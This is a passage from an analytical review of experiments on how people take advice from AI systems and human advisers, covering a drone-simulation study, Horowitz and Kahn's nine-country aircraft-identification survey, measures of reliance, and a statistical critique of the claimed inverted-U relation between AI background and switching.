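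Experiments on other tasks also make the competence account more plausible. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) separated informational influence, where people treat advice as evidence, from normative influence, where they give an adviser more weight than its accuracy justifies. Sixty participants diagnosed fictitious patients from a symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses, each with a two-in-three chance of being right. The diagnoses came from humans or AI systems, presented without faces or voices. The AI advisers had about as much informational influence as the humans but much less normative influence. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, an article on students who resist a robot's wrong mathematical solution, summarises earlier research on robots and computers in similar terms.

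However, Zhong and colleagues told participants how accurate each adviser was, whereas the drone participants had to guess. A more direct test would be to tell some drone participants beforehand that the robot had done badly in trials and others that it had done well. If participants followed the robot because they thought it competent, those told it had done badly should reverse their decisions much less often. Holbrook and colleagues instead gave every participant the same mild warning.

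## Whether changing one's mind was a bias or a sensible use of advice

Someone who is unsure of an answer should often defer to an adviser who is more likely to be right. Patients do this with doctors, and it isn't usually called a bias. If the drone participants believed that the robot was better at the task than they were, deferring to it was reasonable, even though the robot was useless. A high reversal rate therefore doesn't show on its own that participants reasoned badly. Whether they did depends on how good they had reason to think the robot was, and on how much better than them it had to be for deferring to make sense.

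### When it pays to give way

Elementary probability answers the second of these questions. Let *p* again be the chance that the participant's first answer is right, and let *q* be the chance that the adviser is right. The target is either an enemy or an ally, so when the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the adviser is right and the participant wrong in a share *q*(1 − *p*) of all trials, and the opposite happens in a share *p*(1 − *q*). Given a disagreement, the chance that the adviser is right is therefore

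*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

When the participant and the adviser disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right exactly when the adviser's accuracy, *q*, is greater than the participant's, *p*. A participant who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore defer to any adviser who is even slightly more accurate. This holds even if the two tend to make the same mistakes, because the share of cases where only the adviser is right and the share where only the participant is right always differ by *q* − *p*. Whether their mistakes are independent affects only how much there is to gain by deferring.

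For a participant who is right 72% of the time, like the students in Experiment 1, the formula gives these figures:

| Adviser's accuracy | Chance that the adviser is right in a disagreement | Expected disagreements in twelve trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 28% | 6.0 |
| 72% | 50% | 4.8 |
| 80% | 61% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 78% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 3.4 |

Holbrook and colleagues did not propose this benchmark or make the calculations based on it below. A student who believed the robot was right 90% of the time should have expected it to be right in 78% of their disagreements, so reversing would have seemed a good bet. The robot was actually right in only 28% of them, so a reversal was more likely to be wrong than right.

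The 72% figure is an average over easy and hard images, but whether to keep a particular answer depends on the chance that it is right. Someone who believes that the robot is right 80% of the time should keep an answer they are 95% sure of and give up one that is nearly a guess. Participants did something like this, since they had been more confident in the answers they kept. So those who thought the robot better than themselves were not necessarily too stubborn when they held out, as the students did in about 42% of disagreements. Because the confidence ratings were not probabilities, it is impossible to tell whether participants changed their answers at the right level of confidence.

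### Whether participants could have noticed

Nobody told participants which answers were right, but they could notice how often the robot disagreed with them. This was only limited evidence that the robot was unreliable. The average student is wrong three or four times in twelve trials, so even a perfect adviser would disagree that often, compared with six times for the random robot.

Six disagreements in twelve trials are about 2.2 times as likely with a random adviser as with one that is right 90% of the time, and only about 1.5 times as likely as with one that is right 80% of the time. A student who started with odds of nine to one that the robot was right 90% of the time rather than random should still have put the odds at about four to one after all twelve trials. If those were the only two possibilities, a student who was at least 73% sure at the start that the robot was right 90% of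 the time would still have done well, as far as they could tell, to defer to it when they disagreed at the end. At the same rate of disagreement, it would take about 45 trials for the evidence to favour a random adviser by twenty to one.

Participants who had little faith in their own answers could learn even less about the adviser. If *p*, the chance that a participant's own answer is right, is 50%, any adviser will disagree half of the time, whether it is perfect or random, so participants can't judge its accuracy by counting disagreements.

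Students had a better clue in which answers the robot disputed. A good adviser mostly contradicts people when they are unsure, because that is when they tend to be wrong, while a random one contradicts them just as often when they are sure. Suppose that half of a student's answers are 90% likely to be right and the other half 54%, and that the robot disputes half of each kind. A student who could tell the two kinds apart would then have evidence of about five to one that the robot was random rather than 90% accurate. That would justify some suspicion, but it would not overturn a strong belief that the robot was accurate.

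People can use clues of this kind, given time. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) had 46 participants judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, with the difficulty adjusted so that they were right about 71% of the time. Participants then heard opinions from four recorded advisers, who were right either 60% or 80% of the time. Half of the participants never learned whether individual answers were right, yet the more accurate advisers still influenced them more. Their explicit trust ratings did not clearly separate the good advisers from the bad. But participants could compare four advisers and heard from each a hundred times, whereas the drone participants had one robot and twelve trials.

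Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that over a few conversations, a chatbot's earlier mistakes made people less likely to follow it only when they received feedback. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the chatbot argue for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Without feedback, it persuaded 90% of those for whom it had always been right, 88% of those for whom it had been right half of the time, and 89% of those for whom it had always been wrong. With feedback after each conversation, the figures were 95%, 80% and 61%.

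These percentages are high partly because the last question was one the participant had been unsure about, and because a chatbot can give arguments for its answer. In a later experiment, some participants saw only a one-line verdict from the AI, on a question they had felt sure about and got right. Without feedback, fewer than one in five switched to the AI's answer, but again, whether the AI had been right or wrong before made no clear difference. Almost anyone in the drone participants' position would therefore be expected to fail, as they did, to notice that the robot's advice was unreliable.

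### The warning and the missing track record

Holbrook and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, pointing out that the robot had warned that it could make mistakes and then disagreed half the time, so participants might reasonably have concluded that it was faulty and ignored it. Given the odds above, though, the disagreements were poor evidence of a fault, and the warning was mild.

Their case is stronger if one asks why participants trusted the robot. It had no record of success apart from a practice trial, in which it was programmed to agree with them. Nobody gave participants a figure for its accuracy. If they believed that it was more accurate than they were, they must have relied on its claim that it could process such images, on the researchers' introduction of it as a partner that would help, or on what they already thought about machines.

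Some of these grounds are reasonable. People in an experiment can usually assume that an aid is meant to help them, just as a soldier can assume that the army has tested the equipment it issues. But that is a reason to expect some competence, and deferring to an adviser helps only if the adviser is more accurate than oneself. The participants had little information about their own accuracy or the robot's, and most seem to have judged the robot more accurate.

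Jones and colleagues found a similar readiness to trust a chatbot. People relied on it heavily from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. The researchers had expected people to be wary of the chatbot until it had proved reliable.

The drone participants may therefore have misjudged the robot's competence but used its advice sensibly given that judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two kinds of error because they call for different remedies. People who misjudge how often an AI is right may only need to be told its accuracy, while those who know its accuracy and still follow it in the wrong cases may need a stronger incentive to think, or a display that makes the relevant information easier to use.

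Participants may not have been ideal reasoners in other respects, since reliance can shift for reasons unrelated to an adviser's quality. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr and Canan, 2024), 192 people, some of them graduate students at a school for military officers, viewed a series of images with labels from a simulated AI. They did not know that the labels were right 48% of the time. Afterwards, people who had to agree or disagree with each label reported more willingness to delegate the decision to the AI than people who only acknowledged the label. The drone task also made participants respond to every piece of advice, and this alone may have raised their trust a little. However, Humr and Canan measured stated willingness to delegate, not actual reliance.

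### No human adviser gave the same advice

The drone simulation had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether participants would have yielded as often to another student who disagreed at random in the same six trials. Any estimate has to come from other research.

Psychologists have studied advice between people for decades using the judge-adviser design, in which a "judge" answers a question, hears an adviser's opinion and gives a final answer. The drone simulation has the same structure, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a surge of studies since about 2020 that put an AI in the adviser's role. Studies with human advisers usually find that judges give advice too little weight and stay too close to their first answer.

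People often give advice from AI too little weight as well. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Their figures imply that people reversed in about 29% of all disagreements, although the AI was right in about 62% of them. People's final answers in those disagreements were right about 52% of the time, so they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

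The drone participants reversed at least twice as often as the people in the ten datasets, even though their adviser was right in only about 28% of disagreements in the laboratory and 35% online. They clearly did not show the usual reluctance to take advice, but this does not show that they deferred because the adviser was a robot. The people in the ten datasets had a case to examine, and some were practising specialists. The drone participants had only a fading memory of a symbol no longer on the screen, and a partner that claimed to have been watching too. They might have deferred to a human partner just as readily.

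Studies that directly compare human and machine advisers have had mixed results. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) summarises two well-known findings. Logg and colleagues found that people use advice from an algorithm more than advice from a person, even when they cannot see how the algorithm works, a tendency they call algorithm appreciation. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human expert after seeing it make a mistake. The drone participants never saw the AI make a confirmed mistake, the experience that most reliably puts people off algorithms.

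Tolmeijer and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which is closer in subject to the drone simulation. They had 428 adults, recruited online, play drone operators. Some had to shoot down a terrorist drone carrying a bomb before it reached a full football stadium. They chose between three locations after seeing how many people were at each and how likely the wreckage was to kill them, such as an 83% chance of killing 34 people or a 51% chance of killing 87. Others had to decide where a rescue drone should deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Participants had 30 seconds for each choice, and made four choices with advice from a human expert and four with advice from an AI. The advice from both was of equal quality, and none of it was plainly bad.

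The shares of participants who chose something other than the recommended option were:

| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | 50% | 52% |
| Second decision | 49% | 55% |
| Third decision | 46% | 39% |
| Fourth decision | 43% | 38% |

The differences in the last two decisions are statistically significant, and Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that people accepted the AI's advice more often. Averaged over all four decisions, though, participants departed from the human's advice 47% of the time and from the AI's 46% of the time. Their opinions of the advisers differed more than their behaviour did, as they considered the AI more capable and the human expert more morally trustworthy.

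If the same held in the drone simulation, a human adviser would have produced nearly as many reversals as the robot. But the result may not carry over, because Tolmeijer and colleagues did not record what participants would have chosen without advice and so could not measure reversals. Their dilemmas also have no correct answer, whereas recalling a symbol in the drone task is a matter of fact. Earlier research that they cite found people more comfortable with algorithms in objective tasks than in subjective ones, so a robot might have a larger advantage over a human in the drone task.

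The chatbot study did find a large gap on factual questions. In its last experiment, AI advisers persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But both kinds of adviser argued in their own words, so the AI may have been more persuasive because it argued better. A robot that only stated its verdict would not have had that advantage. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task is a cleaner test because the human analyst and the algorithm give identical advice.

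### Scoring good and bad advice separately

A reversal rate doesn't show whether people gave up wrong answers or right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that try to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. About half use a pair of scores that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often a person adopts the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. An ideal decision-maker would score 100% on both.

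Separate scores can show effects that an overall score doesn't show. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people did not get better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

Holbrook and colleagues do not report either score. Calculating them exactly requires a first answer, a final answer and the correct answer for every trial in which the robot disagreed, all of which the experiment recorded. The earlier estimates of how many right and wrong answers participants reversed give approximate scores:

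| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets of Berger and colleagues | 34% | 80% |
| Drone simulation, Experiment 1 | about 72% | about 47% |
| Drone simulation, Experiment 2 | about 62% or 77% | about 30% or 38% |

Each cell for Experiment 2 has two values because the experiment's published accuracy and regression are inconsistent. The first value follows from the accuracy and the second from the regression.

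The students in Experiment 1 accepted good advice 19 percentage points more often than bad advice (72% against 53%). In the ten datasets, the gap was 14 points (34% against 20%). The students were about as good at telling good advice from bad as the people in those studies, including the specialists, but differed mainly in being much more willing to change their minds. Their 72% acceptance of good advice is less impressive than it looks, because the robot's advice was right only by chance and any skill the students showed came from their own memory.

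These scores do not show whether the participants were biased. Guo and colleagues object to defining appropriate reliance as following an AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because people cannot know in advance whether it is right. They instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who knows how accurate the AI is. In the drone task, such a person would ignore the robot, so every reversal counts as over-reliance. But a participant who had good reason to believe the robot was right nine times in ten could always defer to it without any mistake in reasoning, and would still score zero for rejecting bad advice. To identify such participants, the researchers would have had to ask before the first trial how often people expected the robot to be right, but they asked for ratings of its competence only after the last trial.

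## The aircraft-identification experiment in nine countries

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn compared advice from an AI with the same advice from a person, which the drone simulation had not done. Their roughly 9,000 participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and they followed the AI's advice about as often as the person's.

*International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024. The detailed figures below come from the June 2023 preprint. Horowitz and Kahn give the same sample and main findings in the journal abstract.

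### The sample

About 1,000 people took part in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey in the United States and Russia, and Delta Poll ran it elsewhere. The samples represent each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represent only urban adults. Horowitz and Kahn chose countries that had a national AI strategy, mattered in international security and allowed reliable sampling. Most also ranked high for investment in AI.

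The researchers registered four hypotheses in advance. They expected people to follow an AI more if they trusted AI in general, to follow any adviser more if it had undergone more testing, and to follow advice less if they thought they were good at the task themselves. They also expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's background in the subject increased.

The nine-country sample is much broader than the usual American one, but the preprint gives no results by country. The regressions include a separate baseline rate of switching for each country, but the printed table omits these rates, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, Swedes followed the algorithm more often than Chinese participants did. The overall averages also give Sweden as much weight as China.

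### The task and the advice

Participants had to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They first learned three features that distinguish the aircraft: how sharply the wing tapers, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. In five practice rounds, they saw the whole aircraft, had no time limit and found out immediately whether they were right, which gave them some idea of how good they were at the task.

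Ten timed rounds followed, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. The first five were easier because the picture still showed enough of each feature to work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden.

After each answer, a screen told the participant that an algorithm or a human analyst had identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy. It also described the adviser's training, repeated the participant's own answer and asked for a final one. The advice came in eight versions, which combined three choices:

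- The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- It had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was "still undergoing testing".
- Its advice was right or wrong.

In the ninth condition, the control, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

The nine conditions were about equally common, and a participant's condition could change from round to round. On average, participants got advice from an algorithm in four or five of the ten rounds, advice from an analyst in four or five, and no advice in one.

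Every adviser, including those described as having "extensive testing and training", was right half of the time, like the robot in the drone simulation. That description gave participants a sensible reason to listen, but the advice was no more accurate. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a claim about an adviser's quality, not whether they can recognise quality.

The task ended when participants labeled the aircraft, and nobody fired, so they had to imagine that a wrong answer of "enemy" could kill their own pilots and a wrong answer of "friendly" could let an attacker through. Reluctance to kill, which seems to have affected answers in the drone simulation, was therefore much less likely to affect them here.

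### Algorithm against analyst

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the 80,158 rounds with advice. The comparable switching rates in the drone simulation were roughly 30% in the laboratory and 35% online.

The adviser was right or wrong at random, so it must have contradicted participants in about half of the rounds, however accurate they were. A switching rate of 23% means that they reversed their answer in at most about 46% of disagreements, compared with 58% and 67% in the drone simulation. The figure is lower if some people switched after the adviser had agreed with them, which is quite possible in a quick online survey. One plausible reason for the difference is that the aircraft participants could reason from visible features, whereas the drone participants had only their memory of a symbol.

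According to Horowitz and Kahn, the well-tested human analyst influenced people most, but among advisers still in testing, the algorithm influenced people more than the analyst did. They suggest that the public expects different things of the two. A fully trained person inspires the most confidence, but people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a half-trained person, who might make various human mistakes.

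The preprint's regressions give this explanation little support. For the analyst to overtake the algorithm, "extensive testing and training" would have to raise switching more for the analyst than for the algorithm, but it raised switching by 1.6 percentage points for the analyst and 1.7 for the algorithm. Either the analyst and the algorithm barely differed at both levels of testing, or the chart of averages and the regressions use different calculations that the preprint does not explain.

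The preprint's regression covering the whole experiment overstates the effect of AI advice relative to human advice, putting the increase in switching at 4.5 percentage points. The regression includes the 10,002 rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch. It has one variable for AI advice and one for extensive testing, and the rounds without advice score zero on both, as do rounds with a human analyst still in testing. Combining these rounds lowers the baseline group's switching rate from about 22% to about 15%, which makes the AI look more influential by comparison.

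Even if people had followed algorithms and analysts equally, this distortion would have produced an "AI effect" of about four points in the regression. The remaining difference is roughly half a point, which is too small to matter in practice and may be due to chance.

The label "AI" therefore made very little difference on average. Tolmeijer and colleagues found much the same when their drone operators took advice from a human expert and from an AI. Both results make it more likely that the participants in Holbrook's drone simulation would have yielded to a human partner nearly as often as to the robot. They show only that people rely on AI about as much as on a person described in the same words, which may still be too much or too little.

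The finding may also be out of date. The survey took place in 2022, before chatbots came into general use, and people probably understand "AI algorithm" differently now. Kahn and colleagues, who later compared these data with cadets' answers from 2025, argue that the gap matters little because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is a good argument about the identification task, but it gives less reason to think that people still respond to the label "AI algorithm" in the same way.

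### Difficulty, confidence and trust

Other factors moved people more than the adviser's identity did. The regressions give these changes in the switching rate, in percentage points, with the other listed factors held constant:

| | After AI advice | After a human analyst's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harder instead of easier rounds | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Women compared with men | +3.5 | +3.4 |
| Adviser with "extensive testing and training" | +1.7 | +1.6 |
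| Each further practice round correct | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Each step up in education | +0.7 | +0.5 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, but with about 40,000 rounds for each kind of adviser, even very small effects would be. Together with age and country, they account for only about 1.5% of the variation in switching, which is too little to predict whether a particular person will switch in a particular round.

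The effect of difficulty is unsurprising, since people who can see less have more reason to take advice. But the harder rounds always came second, so some of the increase could come from tiredness or from participants having got used to changing their answers.

Practice scores had a clearer effect. After AI advice, people who had got no practice rounds right switched more than 25% of the time, and people with a perfect score switched about 18% of the time. Those with a perfect score switched about 20% of the time when the algorithm was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing, while low scorers switched about equally often in both cases. After advice from the well-tested human analyst, people switched about 24% of the time whatever their practice score.

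Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, which is more accurate than calling it a measure of skill. The average score was 2.65 out of 5, or 53%, barely better than guessing, even though participants could see the whole aircraft for as long as they liked. The standard deviation was 1.21, only slightly more than the 1.12 expected if everyone had had the same 53% chance of being right in each round. Assuming the practice rounds were about equally difficult, luck accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation between people.

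So most of the people who scored five out of five were lucky, and they then held on to their answers more firmly than others did. This is evidence that feedback can make people resist advice even when the feedback is a poor measure of their ability. Inattention may explain some of the pattern, because people who paid no attention would score near chance and change their answers haphazardly.

The evidence on trust, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with seven statements about AI, is harder to interpret. About 46% of participants agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, and 43% agreed that it is dangerous. People with above-average trust were substantially more likely to switch when the algorithm had been extensively tested, but testing made little difference to people with below-average trust. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people must accept the technology before facts about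 a particular system will influence them much. If they are right, an army that publishes its test results will mostly persuade operators who already trust AI.

It is less clear whether trust makes people follow AI. Horowitz and Kahn report that switching generally rose with trust, though not in a straight line. But the coefficient for "AI sentiment" is negative in all four regressions that also account for people's background in AI. If higher scores mean warmer attitudes, people who thought better of AI switched slightly less often, other things being equal. Only one of the four estimates is significant at the 5% level, so they are weak evidence that trust reduces switching, but they don't support the claim that it increases switching. These regressions also leave out about a third of the rounds with AI advice.

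Participants answered the questions about trust after the ten rounds, so their switching may have shaped their answers, as in the drone study. The experiment randomly assigned the descriptions of the adviser's testing, so estimates of their effect do not have this weakness.

### Why switching is not an error rate

Nearly all of these results use the switching rate, which counts participants who correct a mistake on good advice the same as those who abandon a right answer on bad advice. It also includes participants who switch to the opposite answer after the algorithm agrees with them. The study's best-known finding, that switching rises and then falls with AI background, uses the same measure.

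The count reveals little about accuracy. With *p* again the share of first answers that are right, and switches falling evenly on right and wrong ones, the earlier formula for random disagreements implies that a switching rate of *s* changes accuracy by

*s*(1 − 2*p*).

If participants were right 53% of the time in the timed rounds, as they were in practice, about 12 of the 23 switches in every 100 rounds would replace a right answer with a wrong one, and about 11 would do the reverse. Accuracy would fall by only 1.4 percentage points. For people who started out 72% accurate, like the students in the drone simulation, the same switching rate would lower accuracy by about ten points. Mostly correct advice could have raised accuracy in both groups.

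A higher switching rate also does not necessarily mean more bias, since it is sensible to defer to a more accurate adviser. If participants believed the description of the algorithm as extensively tested, and were realistic about their own ability, most of them should have switched whenever it disagreed with them. It disagreed in half of the rounds, and they switched about half that often. By this standard, people who switched 25% of the time used the advice more sensibly than those who switched 18% of the time, although Horowitz and Kahn would place the first group closer to automation bias.

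This applies especially to the last five rounds. One of the three features was hidden, so participants could not always work out the right answer from the picture, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Deferring to an adviser with a good reputation was therefore reasonable, and the researchers could not call it a failure to check.

In one appendix chart, Horowitz and Kahn calculate what share of switches to the adviser's answer corrected a mistake. This separates useful switches from harmful ones, but it leaves out every case in which a participant kept their first answer, so a person who refuses good advice nine times and accepts it once gets a perfect score. Measuring automation bias and algorithm aversion properly requires counting refusals too, as Kahn and colleagues did when they compared the cadets with young members of the public.

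### Civilians in place of soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn give several reasons for studying military decisions by testing the general public. Earlier research often finds that the public's preferences resemble those of elites. AI is also too new in foreign policy for elites to have decades of experience with it. Fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, would use a decision aid to identify aircraft, and Horowitz and Kahn see no reason to think that such personnel would do the task differently from anyone else. Finally, elites in nine countries would be hard to survey and to combine into one sample.

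The point about junior personnel is a fair answer to anyone who wanted a sample of generals or ministers, but junior personnel are still trained. The research on elites and the public that Horowitz and Kahn cite is largely about political behaviour, such as attitudes to war, so it provides little evidence about whether a trained observer can recognise a wing tip in seven seconds.

They also consider it an advantage that the public lacks training that might distort comparisons between countries. That may help such comparisons, though the preprint doesn't make any. But studying people without this training leaves out one of the things most likely to affect what soldiers will do.

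Kahn's later work gives reasons to expect a difference. In their study of accidents, Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's management of the Patriot missile with the US Navy's management of the Aegis combat system. They describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human, and conclude that training, doctrine and certification can lead organisations to use similar technology very differently. In her article for Perry World House, Kahn adds that armed forces have unusual control over the people who use their systems. Participants in the online survey had only five practice rounds and belonged to no unit with rules about when to override a machine.

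The most direct evidence against the assumption comes from the aircraft task, in which West Point cadets later got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for members of the public of similar age and education.

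## How switching rises and falls with knowledge and experience of AI

Horowitz and Kahn's best-known result concerns background in AI, their term for familiarity, knowledge and experience combined. They predicted in advance that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it. People who know a little would rely on it too much, because they think they understand it and have not yet learned where it fails. People who know a lot would rely on it about as much as its performance warrants.

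If they are right, an army that gave all its operators a one-day introduction to AI might make the wary ones overconfident.

### Overconfident beginners

The prediction draws on two findings in psychology. The older one is the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) recounts the classic example, in which the worst quarter of participants in a logic test scored at around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same skill as producing one, so people who lack the skill cannot see their mistakes.

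The newer finding is the "beginner's bubble". In *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018), people learned unfamiliar tasks, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They were not overconfident at the start, but after a few cases they formed bold theories full of errors, and their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Their confidence then levelled off for a while as their accuracy slowly improved, before rising again.

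The Dunning–Kruger effect predicts that people who know nothing will be the most overconfident, whereas in the beginner's bubble they start out modest. Only the beginner's bubble resembles the first half of Horowitz and Kahn's hypothesis, and the hypothesis doesn't include the bubble's later rise in confidence.

Both findings also concern people's confidence in themselves, whereas the hypothesis concerns their reliance on a machine. Horowitz and Kahn connect the two by assuming that people who overrate their understanding of AI will also overrate the AI. That may be so, but overconfidence can also make people rely on AI too little. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied 249 people for *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted.

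The aircraft survey cannot show whether the people in the middle were overconfident, because none of its measures compares what they thought they knew about AI with what they actually knew.

### What goes into the index

The AI background index runs from 0 to 1 and has three parts:

- Familiarity counts for two-fifths. It depends on whether people had heard about AI from friends or family, in the news, from other sources or not at all.
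- Experience also counts for two-fifths. It combines whether people had done any programming with whether they had used a particular application and thought that it used AI.
- Knowledge counts for one-fifth and is the score on two quiz questions.

Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge less weight because the quiz was hard. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions fully correctly.

With these weights, someone who got both quiz questions wrong could still score 0.8. Someone who got both right, but had never used AI or heard about it from anyone, would score 0.2, slightly below the average of 0.23. A high score therefore mostly means that a person had come across AI a lot. The hypothesis is about people who know enough to recognise AI's limits, and they may not be the people with high scores.

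### The fitted curve

Horowitz and Kahn ran one regression for the whole index and one for each of its parts, using only the rounds in which the advice came from an algorithm. The regressions predict these switching rates:

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

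Familiarity makes the most difference, but even the most familiar people switched more often than the least familiar. On knowledge, 25 people got full marks. Together they received an algorithm's advice in only about 110 rounds, so the 16% comes from a curve fitted almost entirely to other people's answers.

To let the curve bend, Horowitz and Kahn included the square of the index in the regression. If *x* is a person's index score, background changes the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the odds) by

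1.289*x* − 1.547*x*².

Switching rises with the score until the slope of the fitted curve, 1.289 − 3.094*x*, reaches zero at a score of about 0.42, then falls because of the squared term. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so at least that many were on the rising side of the curve.

Horowitz and Kahn do not print the turning point or say which score the final 16% belongs to, but both follow from the coefficients. Starting from their 20% for a score of zero, the formula gives:

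| Index score | Predicted switching |
|---|---|
| 0 (lowest possible) | 20% |
| 0.20 (median) | 23% |
| 0.31 (third quartile) | 24% |
| 0.42 (turning point) | 25% |
| 0.52 | 24% |
| 0.83 | 20% |
| 0.90 (highest observed) | 19% |
| 1.00 (highest possible) | 16% |

The 16% is therefore the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1.0, which no participant had. The preprint gives the highest score as 0.86 in one place and 0.90 in another. For either score, the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

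Predicted switching drops below its starting level only above an index score of 0.83. The index has an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so at most about 6% of participants can have scored that high, whatever the shape of the distribution, and the true share is probably far smaller.

The rise is also modest. People at the turning point switch once more in every twenty rounds with AI advice than people with no background, and about once more in every eighty than people with a median background.

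Horowitz and Kahn also plotted the average switching rate at each level of background, without a regression. These averages peak much earlier than the fitted curve, near the mean and median of the index. They then decline while the fitted curve is still rising, and level off beyond the third quartile.

The preprint attributes the difference to the regression's control variables, its separate baseline for each country, and its clustered standard errors, which allow for similarity among one person's answers. The standard errors cannot be a cause, since they affect the margin of error but not the curve. The parabola may be part of the cause. In log-odds, it has to fall as steeply as it rose, so it cannot follow a quick rise, a small dip and a plateau.

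### Whether switching falls at the top

The squared term is statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.02). This is evidence that the relationship is curved, but it does not show whether switching ever falls.

*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) explains that a regression with a squared term can falsely indicate an inverted U when the true relationship is logarithmic. A logarithm rises steeply at first and then more and more slowly, but it never falls. Under realistic conditions, the regression gives this false result every time.

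A fitted parabola can show a decline that is not in the data, because it cannot flatten out and stay flat. In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) illustrates this with a study of 188 workers that found creativity to be highest at moderate levels of AI use. On a seven-point scale of AI use, 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply among the lightest users, and there were so many of them that the curve had to start steep and then bend. It then fell among the heavy users, although their own data did not show a decline. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users, the inverted U disappeared.

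The aircraft data are lopsided in the same way, with half of the participants in the bottom fifth of the scale. If switching rose sharply among people with little background and then levelled off, the coefficients could have been much the same as if it had risen and then fallen.

Simonsohn's alternative, published in 2018 as *Two Lines*, splits the data at a breakpoint and fits a separate line to each side. An inverted U requires a significant upward slope on the left and a significant downward slope on the right. An algorithm sets the breakpoint to make the weaker of the two slopes more likely to reach significance. The creativity study clearly failed this test (*p* = 0.81). Horowitz and Kahn's preprint does not report a two-lines test, although their data would be enough to run one.

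The curve does have some support. The researchers predicted it before collecting the data, and all three parts of the index bend in the same direction. The plotted averages, which don't depend on a fitted parabola, also fall after their peak.

But those averages pool nine countries. They could show a hump even if background made no difference within any country, because people in a few countries might have had middling backgrounds in AI and also changed their answers a lot. The regression does account for countries but, unlike the plot, assumes a parabola. A two-lines test with country baselines would account for countries without assuming a parabola.

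Even if people with more knowledge and experience of AI do switch less, that would not show that their background is the cause, because the researchers did not assign people to know more or less about AI. The regression controls for age, gender, education, political views, practice scores and attitudes to AI, but it cannot control for every other difference between a programmer and someone who has never heard of AI, such as how carefully they read a survey.

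The preprint fits the curve only to rounds with advice from an algorithm. Fitting the same curve to the rounds with advice from a human analyst would be an easy way to test why knowledge and experience of AI matter. If they matter because they change how people see AI, the rise and fall in switching should be weaker or absent in the human-analyst rounds. If the pattern looks the same, it probably reflects a general readiness to change answers.

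The regression omits a third of the AI-advice rounds, and it would also be useful to know which people these came from. Political views are missing for 22% of all rounds and the trust score for 18%. People could answer "don't know" to the statements about AI that make up the trust score, and those who know nothing about AI seem especially likely to have done so. If the regression omits those who did, the low end of the curve, where the hypothesis predicts aversion, is based on an unusual selection of people who know nothing about AI.

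The regression holds trust in AI constant, but Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a person's background in AI may affect switching partly through trust. If so, the fitted curve leaves out part of the effect they wanted to measure.

### Whether people with more background used the advice better

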